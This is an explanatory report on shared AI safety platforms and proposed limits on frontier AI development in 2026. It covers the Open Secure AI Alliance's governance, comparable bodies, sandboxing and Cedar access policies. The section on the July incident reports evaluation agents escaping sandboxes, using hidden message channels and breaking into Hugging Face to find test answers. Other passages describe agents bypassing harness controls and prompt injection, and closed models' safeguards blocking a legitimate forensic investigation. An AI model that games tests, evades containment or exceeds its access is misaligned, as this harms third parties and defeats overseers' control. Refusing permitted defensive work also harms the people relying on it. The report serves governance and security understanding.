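# Shared AI safety platforms and tools as an alternative to agreed limits on AI development

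## Shared safety tools and agreed limits on AI development

Shared AI safety tools are software, tests and reporting systems that several organisations build together and that others can use to make AI systems more secure or better behaved. Agreed limits on AI development are restrictions that several developers or governments accept on the training, internal use, release or rate of improvement of AI models. Both approaches are meant to reduce the risk that AI systems do serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their operators did not intend. Each gained powerful supporters in the second half of 2026. Nvidia, the world's most valuable chipmaker, and 36 other organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance (the Alliance) to build open security tools. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most capable models, called for slower development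 of the most advanced AI.

The Safetensors file format is a simple example of a shared tool. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, and people share models by copying files of those numbers. Some older formats can also carry program code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, which an attacker can use to break into a computer. Safetensors, developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, leaves no room for such code. Hugging Face has offered it to the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after widely used open-source AI software. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founding announcement, lists it among the members' contributions. Anyone may adopt the format, and it does not restrict what sort of model the file holds.

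Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one such limit, a waiting period, on 30 November 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a developer that had trained a markedly more capable model would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors. A regulator could lengthen the wait, and there would be limited exceptions for safety work. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Unlike a file format, such a rule would bind developers that did not want it.

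*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic has meanwhile chosen a 14-day version for itself. A self-imposed rule like this is not an agreed limit, because it doesn't bind the company's rivals and the company can drop it at any time. The same is true of the training delays that Anthropic and OpenAI imposed on themselves in the autumn of 2026.

Limits also vary widely in severity. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report, described a range of international agreements that Amodei had sketched in September, most of which stop well short of a halt. The easiest to agree on would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on self-improving models harder still, and a general slowdown or pause hardest of all.

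### Models, agents and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. This makes rules for them harder to draft. Amodei wants new law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but UA.News noted that his essay set no threshold for computing power or capability and left that choice to a regulator. Start-ups and developers of open models therefore cannot yet tell whether such a law would apply to them.

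Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's service and get answers back, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and alter them. The Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) released one such model, GLM 5.2, in June 2026. Forkast reports that it has 744 billion parameters and an MIT licence, a standard licence that permits almost any use.

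Whether a model's weights are open or closed determines who controls its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and may add a separate safeguard model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or disallowed. The provider of a closed model can put every outside request through both. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the safeguard model and retrain the main one until it stops refusing. Nvidia concedes that people can remove the guardrails from open models, but argues that keeping weights closed does not stop determined attackers either.

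A language model by itself only produces output. It becomes an AI agent when software called a harness connects it to tools, so that it can carry out a sequence of actions on computer systems. According to The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Forms 37-Member Open Secure AI Alliance and Open-Sources NOOA Framework* (2026), the harness gives the model its context, executes actions, tracks progress and determines when a task is done. For example, when a programmer asks an agent to repair a faulty program, the harness gives the model the code, runs any test the model requests and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the program works or the harness ends it.

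Since some of those actions could do damage, developers put agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a program or agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that limit both the code a model can run and the effects it can have outside them. A harness does not provide this isolation. NOOA, a research framework for harnesses that Nvidia published when the Alliance launched, can run code written by a model, but its internal checks are "not a containment boundary", according to its documentation. The Hacker News pointed out that anyone who uses NOOA to run such code also has to supply a sandbox.

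### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several of the keys and passwords that its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. It did not know which model had powered the attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

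OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, an evaluation, or structured test, of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI used versions that refused fewer requests and left off the safeguard models that normally screen for dangerous cyber activity. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the open internet, but they got past those controls, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

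No person directed the attack, and by OpenAI's account it grew out of cheating on a test. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. Many agents continued after finding the right answer because they had read that the grading program would also check how they got it, but OpenAI's version did not. The break-in did not improve their scores.

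Most of what the public knows about the escape comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. This excluded important events in the preceding weeks. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

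Hugging Face's defence drew at least as much attention as the attack. After an AI-assisted monitoring system flagged the intrusion, the security team had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried closed frontier models, but the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's.

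The team switched to GLM 5.2 and ran it on its own machines. Analysis agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours, rather than the usual days. None of the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) emphasized in its 20 July headline that an American company had needed a Chinese model for this work.

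Nvidia took the episode as proof that defenders need open models at the frontier. Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The two accounts also differ on what GLM 5.2 did. Nvidia says the model helped contain the intrusion, whereas Hugging Face credits it with the forensic analysis and describes containment as closing the security hole, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

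A provider can also avoid blocking defenders' requests by relaxing its safeguards for those it has vetted. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. One investigation hampered by blocked requests is therefore a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, but weak evidence that closed models cannot handle such investigations. GLM 5.2 also helped only after the break-in and had no effect on whether OpenAI's agents stayed in their sandbox.

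OpenAI called the earlier failure a "warning shot", promised more isolated sandboxes and closer monitoring, and said that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks would include "pacing capabilities when needed". The incident was thus an argument for both better tools and slower development.

### From July to December 2026

Nvidia's announcement explicitly links the Alliance to the incident, presenting the blocked investigation as the case for open tools. The incident is less closely connected to the calls for a slowdown. OpenAI linked the two in August, but the Los Angeles Times reports a more immediate cause for the agreement among industry leaders in September: the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of the threat AI poses to humanity.

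- 27 July: Nvidia and its partners launched the Alliance. Its planned work included finding software vulnerabilities, verifying the identity of agents, distributing models securely and auditing what agents do, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia, tech leaders launch open alliance to strengthen AI security*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founders, as Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, observed.
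- 28 July: Reece (2026) drew attention to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories. It argued that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks.
- August: The Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for confidential reports of AI incidents and of near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* presented it as an addition to the members' technical tools.
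- 12 September: Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him, as did Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. By 16 September Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, was describing a growing rift in the industry over regulation.
- Also in September: OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, Lotz reported. In the same month the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects.
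- 30 November: Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model, the long and costly first stage, from November until at least January. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.
- 1 December: Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, which it had developed with Microsoft and other Alliance partners. The suite combines common definitions of risk, tests for them and further training to correct the weaknesses that the tests find, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* explained. Nvidia also announced that OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, would come to products from Perplexity and ServiceNow, according to Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local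 AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*.

The new tools and delays came a day apart, mostly from different companies. SpaceXAI is an exception because it belongs to the Alliance and Musk supported the call for a slowdown.

### Three questions

Safety tools include sandboxes, which confine agents, test suites, which measure models, and reporting schemes, which pass on news of failures. OpenAI already had sandboxes in July, and its agents got out of them. A tool's name is therefore a poor guide to the protection it gives, which depends on how it works, who maintains it and what it leaves uncovered.

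The governance of the shared platforms may favour Nvidia, which started the Alliance and sells the hardware on which companies run open models. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Nvidia also expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Agreed limits raise a similar concern. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful laboratories in one country set the standards and the permitted speed for everyone else.

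Shared tools may not be able to replace limits on development, because a tool protects only where someone chooses to run it. In July, OpenAI deliberately left its production safeguards off for a test it considered necessary. A limit could cover such a decision if developers or governments agreed on one and could check that everyone kept to it. At the end of November, both Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's ceiling were still proposals.

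## Who runs the platforms, who pays and who decides

Companies are wary of giving code to a project that a competitor controls, so they usually place joint work with a host organisation, a non-profit that owns the project's name, holds its money and runs its websites and mailing lists. The Linux Foundation, which now hosts the Alliance, is the best-known host in open-source software. OASIS, a technical standards body, hosts the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an older industry project with similar aims.

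Such a project sets out its rules in a charter. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) is a fair example. It covers OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation project for securing widely used open-source software, whose work the Alliance builds on. A governing board guides OpenSSF, which raises money for working groups and software projects. Each group or project has its own charter, and anyone can take part, whether or not their employer is a member. A volunteer can therefore help write the software without having any say over the budget.

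The host also keeps some power. The Linux Foundation hosts the Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes hardware that shields data while a processor is working on it. Under a Foundation agreement, the consortium's governing board can change the charter only with the Foundation's approval. Before a company can join the consortium, it must also be a member of the Foundation, which charges corporate members an annual fee. In many of the Foundation's projects, the members that pay most appoint one director each, while those in the cheaper tiers elect a few directors between them, so members that pay more have more say on the board, though not in strict proportion to what they pay.

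A technical committee below the board usually decides what code and documents the project accepts. It can accept only contributions that meet the project's legal terms. CoSAI publishes source code and models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and documents and data under CC-BY 4.0. Both licences permit commercial use. Technical contributors have to sign a licence agreement and a promise not to assert patents. Without that promise, a company could help write a standard and later sue the firms that followed it.

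Members of most platforms have few duties beyond paying their fees and behaving decently. SAFE would go further: participants would agree to report certain failures of their AI agents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

### From 37 founders to a waiting list

On 4 August 2026, eight days after the Alliance launched with 37 organisations, NVIDIA said it had more than 120 members. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists the financial firms BlackRock, Capital One and Visa among the newcomers, along with the chipmaker Intel. Financial firms like these mostly buy AI systems and have to defend against attacks, so they have good reason to want better tools, but they have no frontier model to test or slow down.

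Vetting has since slowed the Alliance's growth. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told an open-source conference in Prague in October that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds of companies". Tech.eu, which reported his remarks, found more than 100 companies on the Alliance's website, roughly the number Nvidia had announced in August. Weatherford said some applicants might be unwelcome but gave no criteria for rejecting them. Whoever vets applicants therefore has considerable influence over the Alliance's later decisions, because organisations still in the queue cannot vote.

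Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were absent in October. According to The Stack, Amodei explained Anthropic's absence by saying he was worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety tests for all AI models. He objected to the Alliance's belief in open models, so changing the host would not have resolved his objection.

The other absences are harder to explain. The open letter that led to the Alliance asked the White House to support open-source AI, and OpenAI and Google both signed it. Both have also released open-weight models, as has Meta. When someone in Prague asked Weatherford why OpenAI was not a member, he said that a number of big companies had not signed up, then talked about the queue to join without saying whether OpenAI was in it.

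These gaps are awkward for a body that wants the industry to learn from its accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. SiliconANGLE noted that ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Neither company would have to report a similar failure to SAFE unless it chose to take part. The day after the launch, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, that the major frontier developers had to take part and that the industry needed agreed rules on liability for agents that exceed their scope.

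### The move to the Linux Foundation

At first the Alliance had no independent host. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) wrote that a coalition "largely directed by a single company" was a little troubling, and wondered why Nvidia had not used the Linux Foundation from the start. Alan Shimel, who founded the site that published the article, had asked for "one neutral home" soon after the launch.

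The Linux Foundation announced the transfer on 2 September, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), and issued a press release on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). It was already a founding member of the Alliance, as it announced in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (Linux Foundation, 2026), and had published the SAFE draft in August. Since the transfer, it has run the website and decided on applications. A firm that competes with Nvidia can now contribute code without handing it to a project that Nvidia owns.

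It is unclear whether the transfer changed who makes the decisions. In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had no charter, fee schedule or list of directors, only a link to an enrolment page run by the Linux Foundation. The Foundation describes its governance as neutral, and its other projects make that plausible, but outsiders would need the charter to check it. A board with one vote per member would dilute Nvidia's influence among more than a hundred organisations. If the members that pay most appoint the directors, a few big companies could outvote everyone else, even with a neutral host.

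The clearest evidence of who bears the cost is the software that members have handed over. SiliconANGLE listed the contributions that members described at the Black Hat security conference in August:

- Okta supplied software for identifying agents, and Palo Alto Networks two tools called Agent Guard and Agent Watch.
- Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, and a toolkit for building agents.
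- Microsoft provided PyRIT, a toolkit for identifying risks, and three other projects.
- Red Hat offered a project that translates written policy into controls on running systems.
- Uber gave a system that reconstructs what an agent did and why, which the company runs on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.
- Nvidia added Garak, which scans language models for weaknesses, and the OpenShell sandbox.

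Software of this kind is expensive to develop, but most of it existed before the Alliance did. A company that donates a finished tool has not necessarily promised to maintain it. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, also wondered how anyone would validate code from so many contributors. He thought digital signatures might help, but noted that open-source projects run largely on volunteers. A signature proves where code came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code works.

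Organisations make a firmer commitment when they join Akrites, another Linux Foundation project on which the Alliance builds. Akrites coordinates the repair of security flaws in critical open-source software. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced it in June, the founding members pledged engineers, security expertise and money, and other organisations were invited to join if they contributed engineering resources or funding. Unlike a donation of code, a loan of engineers provides people who can still fix the code a year later.

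### How a draft becomes a shared rule

The Alliance develops common rules through Requests for Comments (RFCs). In early September its website listed one current RFC, the proposal for SAFE, so it is the best example of how the procedure works and who can stop a proposal.

A working group wrote the first draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names contributors from five companies, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, along with other members of the Alliance. The drafters have the most freedom in the process because they choose what the document covers and everyone after them reacts to their text. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, one of the five companies will own another.

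On 4 August the draft went up on GitHub, a website where people store and edit code and documents together. Outsiders can open an issue, which is a public note about a problem, or submit a pull request, which contains the exact change they want. A hospital worried about its patients' data might open an issue asking for stricter confidentiality, or submit a pull request that rewords the relevant paragraph.

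Anyone with a free account can usually propose a change to a public GitHub project by opening a pull request. Only people with permission to edit the project's files can accept it, and they can also decline it or leave it unanswered. The proposer's main protection is that the request and any reply normally stay public. The Foundation's announcement has no closing date for comments, no list of the people who can accept changes and no rule for settling disagreements.

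Adoption is even less clear. The announcement presents the text as the start of a discussion, and SAFE was still a proposal when Campus Technology described it in September. The draft recommends independent governance for SAFE, with representatives from across the field, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. Someone must still decide when the text is final and who fills the first seats. In a project structured like OpenSSF, the governing board would probably be involved in those decisions, and it could also delay an approved scheme by withholding its funding.

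Even then, each company can refuse to take part. Axios pointed out that SAFE has no safe harbour, which would legally protect firms that disclose damaging details about themselves. A company's lawyers may therefore block its participation after its engineers have helped write the rules. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but he said this in the week the draft was published, before any firm had to sign up to it.

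CoSAI has a more detailed procedure. It asks contributors to discuss a change first, either in a GitHub issue or on the relevant group's mailing list. Changes to its framework of AI risks and controls then go through a technical review and, separately, a decision by the wider community, which can reject an edit that has no technical faults. The process is slower, but contributors know beforehand where their proposal could fail.

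Members of the Alliance can also bypass the RFC procedure by building and releasing something together, as with Model Risk Bench, a test suite that Nvidia released in December. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Nvidia and Microsoft developed its list of risks, and Cisco, Hugging Face, Scale AI and several other partners are contributing to the suite. The magazine's account mentions no round of public comment. The testing company Artificial Analysis has already built the list into a public ranking of models. This route is quicker and not improper, but Nvidia and Microsoft have in effect chosen the categories by which that ranking compares their own models with their competitors'.

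### Four other ways to run a platform

The Frontier Model Forum has the narrowest membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its founding announcement limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and support the Forum's work. The members fund the Forum, and they set up a research fund of more than $10 million with several philanthropic donors. The Forum publishes technical reports on testing and managing frontier models, and in 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. By then, all four of the large developers missing from the Alliance belonged to the Forum.

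CoSAI is easier to join. It has a Project Governing Board and a Technical Steering Committee. OASIS launched it in July 2024 with Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as leading sponsors and Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI among the others. Nvidia was already working with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on AI security two years before the Alliance began, so a general refusal to cooperate with Nvidia cannot explain those three companies' absence from the Alliance. CoSAI mostly produces guidance on topics such as securing the AI supply chain and designing agents safely, and it does not ask its sponsors to take a position on open-weight models.

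ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) builds and maintains open-source tools that online services can use to find and review harmful material. It started in February 2025 with Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox as partners and more than $27 million from technology companies and philanthropies for its first four years. Because it has staff and a budget, it can maintain a tool after the original author has lost interest, but it depends on donors, who may not renew their grants.

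NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, convened the last of the four in February 2024. More than 200 organisations, including companies, universities, civil-society groups and local governments, joined what is now called the NIST AI Consortium. Each signs a research agreement with the agency and contributes expertise, data or other resources. The consortium helps develop voluntary guidelines and evaluation methods.

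| Body | Form | Who can take part | Who contributes money or work | Who decides | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Linux Foundation project | Organisations that pass the Foundation's vetting; the public can comment on drafts | Members contribute code; no fee schedule on its website in early September | No charter or list of directors on its website in early September | Donated tools, draft of SAFE |
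| Frontier Model Forum | Industry non-profit | Developers of frontier models | Member companies; philanthropies also support the research fund | Member companies | Technical reports, research grants, information-sharing agreement |
| CoSAI | OASIS open project | Sponsors, and contributors who sign its legal agreements | Sponsors and contributors | Governing board and technical committee | Security guidance, framework of risks and controls |
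| ROOST | Independent non-profit | Partner companies and outside developers | Technology companies and philanthropies | Its own board and staff | Open-source tools for online safety |
| NIST AI Consortium | Convened by a US agency | Organisations that sign a research agreement | Government and members | NIST | Voluntary guidelines, methods of evaluation |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies outside the Alliance, hope to open another body of their own by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet that relayed a report by The Information. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would be separate from government. It would set practical standards for the three companies' public safety commitments and help developers before they release new models. As of September, the founders had not decided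 whether SAFA would evaluate models itself.

The three companies had, however, begun to look for someone to lead SAFA. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who once ran the White House science office. Either would bring government experience, but the companies would still choose who leads an organization meant to make their own promises more precise.

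In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a stronger standards body, backed by the US government. He compared it to FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. A body with those powers could enforce a limit on development. SAFA, as ETV Bharat described it in September, would be closer to a Frontier Model Forum that published standards.

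### Votes for researchers, civil society and users

People often call a body "multi-stakeholder" if it includes several kinds of participant, but their influence can differ greatly. A researcher may be free to comment on a draft, sit on an advisory committee or hold a vote that can defeat a proposal. The companies need the researcher's agreement only in the last case.

The Alliance invites "industry, researchers, and government partners" to join. The invitation does not mention civil-society groups or members of the public who use AI systems or are affected by them. SAFE's proposed membership is wider. Campus Technology lists the companies that build and host AI, independent security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, standards organisations and enterprise customers, but not individual users.

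Axios reported that governments would take part in SAFE as "non-controlling observers". Companies may speak more freely about their mistakes if regulators don't help run the exchange. The proposal draws on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which is likewise separate from the agency that punishes pilots. But governments are the only participants that could make a recommendation compulsory, and they would have no part in the decisions.

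In its announcement of SAFE, the Linux Foundation calls for independent governance but does not give a number of seats for researchers or the public. These numbers would be easy to add while the text is still a draft. The rule that no part of the industry may control the findings would be stronger if, for example, independent researchers held a third of the votes and large companies could not choose them.

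Only frontier developers can be members of the Frontier Model Forum, so researchers, civil society and users have no votes. Its founders promised an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds, but advisers cannot overrule the companies. CoSAI gives outsiders more of a role. When it launched, OASIS said that experts from academia and industry would sit on the technical committee that oversees the project's working groups. Sponsors mainly influence the governing board, which sits above the committee and manages the overall agenda.

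No general body of users or researchers elects ROOST's board. People outside it can still copy its open-source tools and develop them in another direction, as they can with open-source code that members give to the Alliance. This right to "fork" a project is a real check on whoever runs it, though it works best for people with the skill and money to maintain their own version. Forking doesn't help with a reporting scheme such as SAFE, because nobody can copy the confidential reports or the trust of the companies that submit them.

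The NIST consortium has the broadest membership of the five, with universities and civil-society groups alongside the companies. Members work on guidelines together, but NIST decides what to publish, so no member can veto the result. Citizens have an indirect say through the government they elect, which can also change the agency's priorities. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration changed the name of NIST's AI Safety Institute, around which the consortium had formed, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Experts cited by ETV Bharat doubt that the centre has the technical and financial resources to examine difficult frontier systems thoroughly.

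## Tools that confine AI agents and record what they do

A company that wants to keep an AI agent within limits can write the limits into the agent's instructions or restrict the computer the agent works on. A correctly set up restriction can hold even when the model ignores its instructions. Many of the tools that Alliance members have shared act on the computer rather than on the instructions.

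The most prominent of these tools is the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia announced on 28 September 2026. It combines the OpenShell sandbox with Sentry, a design for watching agents from separate hardware. Nvidia said more than 100 organisations were working with the technology. The platform is Nvidia's own, although Nvidia says it supports the Alliance's mission. Anthropic has not joined the Alliance but has worked with Nvidia to connect its agent service to the platform. According to The Free Press Journal's *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'*, OpenAI was missing from the public list of partners, though OpenAI and Nvidia both say it is involved.

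Nvidia (2026) compares the platform to a web browser. Browsers became much safer when they started to run each page in its own sandbox, so that a malicious page could not infect the rest of the computer. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but an agent needs far more access than most web pages do. It is useful because it can open files, use accounts and send messages, so its sandbox has to allow some of these actions, and most of the hard decisions are about what to allow.

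### One request, seven layers

The Open Secure AI Alliance divides an agent system into seven layers and describes each in a line. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company tells an agent to read the file of customer 4821 and send a summary to a colleague in the claims team. The table shows how that request passes through the seven layers.

| Layer | Input | Check | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and inference | The clerk's words and, later, the text of the file | The model's training and any safeguard model | Text that proposes a step or summarises the file |
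| Agent and context | The proposed step, the agent's memory, the available tools | Whether a tool fits the step | A plan and a choice of tool |
| Guest harness | The chosen tool and its settings | Whether the request is complete and in the right form | A formal request to open the file or send the message |
| Policy, identity and governance | The request, with the identities of the clerk and the agent | Access rules, budgets and any approval needed | Permission or refusal |
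| Enforcement | The decision and the attempted action | Whether the action matches what the rules allow | The file, a sent message or an error |
| Containment and recovery | Signs of trouble | Whether the agent has crossed its boundary | A stopped agent, cancelled access, restored data |
| Trusted foundation | The state of the machine and its traffic | Whether the hardware and software are genuine | Protected keys and a reliable record |

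The agent has to read the file and send the message as separate actions, so it goes through the middle layers at least twice. Few products cover every layer. OpenShell mainly covers the policy and enforcement layers, and Sentry mainly covers the last two.

### Before the agent acts

The model first receives the clerk's request and proposes opening the file. In a later round, it receives the file's contents and writes the summary. Its training or a safeguard model may make it refuse, but neither can guarantee an accurate summary. Shivam, in *Nvidia's AI safety platform will not take away agents' autonomy*, describes another risk, prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a document, website or email that an agent will process. A letter in the customer's file could contain such instructions, and the model might follow them as if the clerk had written them.

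If the insurer uses a closed model, the model's developer also receives the customer's details. In March 2026, Nvidia described a privacy router in OpenShell that keeps sensitive material on local open models and uses outside models such as Claude only when the company's policy permits it. The router will still send customer files to an outside model if nobody has configured it to treat them as sensitive.

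In the next layer, the agent plans its work and chooses its tools. It may also install a skill, a package of instructions or code for a particular job, such as reading insurance forms. Nvidia warned in the same post that a skill from a third party amounts to an unreviewed program with access to the user's files. A digital signature reduces this risk. The publisher uses a secret key to compute the signature from the skill's exact contents, and the user's computer checks it against the skill with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the skill.

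A careless or malicious publisher can still sign a harmful skill. OpenShell can let an agent install a verified skill while blocking unreviewed programs, so the protection depends on the quality of the review. Agents can also start other agents, which may inherit permissions they don't need. For example, a helper that only summarizes a file needs the file's text but not access to a mail account.

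The harness turns the agent's choice into a formal request to act. Many harnesses have their own guardrails, but these run in the same environment as the agent, so an agent that gains control of that environment may be able to bypass them. Nvidia said recent incidents followed this pattern, with agents bypassing controls in the application to finish their tasks. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service therefore runs the loop that directs an agent on one server and carries out the agent's work in sandboxes elsewhere.

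### Who is asking, and what the rules allow

If the agent logs in with the clerk's password, the customer database cannot distinguish between them. IBM's Agent Identity technology, which works with OpenShell, can. The audit record names the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. A companion product, HashiCorp Vault, can issue credentials that expire after a short time, so a stolen one soon stops working. Neither product can detect whether the clerk wanted a particular action. If she asked for one summary, an agent with a valid identity could still open ten other files in her name.

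The system next needs rules about what this agent may do. Programmers often bury such rules in an application's code, where auditors have trouble finding them and a single misplaced "not" can open a file to everyone. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a language that keeps the rules separate. Amazon uses Cedar in its cloud services and has contributed it to the Alliance. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids something, and specifies who may or may not do what, to which resource and under what conditions. The insurer could write three:

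```
permit(
  principal == Agent::"claims-assistant",
  action == Action::"ReadFile",
  resource in Folder::"open-claims"
);

permit(
  principal == Agent::"claims-assistant",
  action == Action::"SendMessage",
  resource in Team::"claims"
);

forbid(
  principal,
  action == Action::"SendMessage",
  resource
)
when { context.containsMedicalData };
```

The first policy lets the agent read files in the folder of open claims. The second lets it send messages to members of the claims team. The third stops everyone, including the agent, from sending a message that contains medical data.

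When the agent tries to act, the application sends a request to Cedar. Cedar allows the request only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does.

| Request | P | F | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer 4821's file, an open claim | First policy | Empty | Allow |
| Delete the file | Empty | Empty | Deny |
| Send the claims colleague a summary without medical data | Second policy | Empty | Allow |
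| Send the claims colleague a summary with medical data | Second policy | Third policy | Deny |

Cedar denies any action that no policy permits, so it blocks deleting files without a specific rule against it. In the last row, a prohibition overrides a permission. This happens regardless of the order of the policies, so a manager who later adds a broad permission for the claims team cannot accidentally cancel the ban on medical data.

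Cedar doesn't read the message's text, so the ban still depends on another part of the application to decide whether the message contains medical data. If that part gets it wrong, Cedar will give the wrong answer too.

Missing information is more dangerous. If a policy refers to something the request does not include, evaluating the policy causes an error and Cedar ignores it. Ignoring a permission can only reduce access, but if Cedar ignores the ban on medical data, the message goes out. A separate program, the validator, helps prevent this by checking policies in advance against a description of the data that requests should contain. It can only rule out such errors for requests that fit the description.

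### What mathematicians can prove about a policy

There is unusually good evidence that Cedar applies its policies correctly. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how they wrote a simplified model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the model:

- If any prohibition matches a request, Cedar denies it.
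- If no permission matches, Cedar also denies it.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permission matched it.
- Neither the order of the policies nor duplicates among them affect the decision.
- Cedar can skip policies that are irrelevant to a request without changing the result.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as an attempt to compare a number with a name.
- Cedar's functions always finish.

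Companies run a separate program written in Rust, which has about 15,700 lines of code, compared with 1,700 in the Lean model. The proofs do not apply to it directly, so the case for trusting it rests on extensive testing. The team judged that tools for proving things about Rust programs were not yet good enough. It therefore generates millions of random policies and requests, runs both versions on them and investigates any disagreement. By 2024 these comparisons and other automated tests had exposed 21 bugs. Six came from comparing the two versions' decisions, the part that matters most for security. The proofs were clearly worth the effort too, as work on them had already uncovered four other bugs in the validator.

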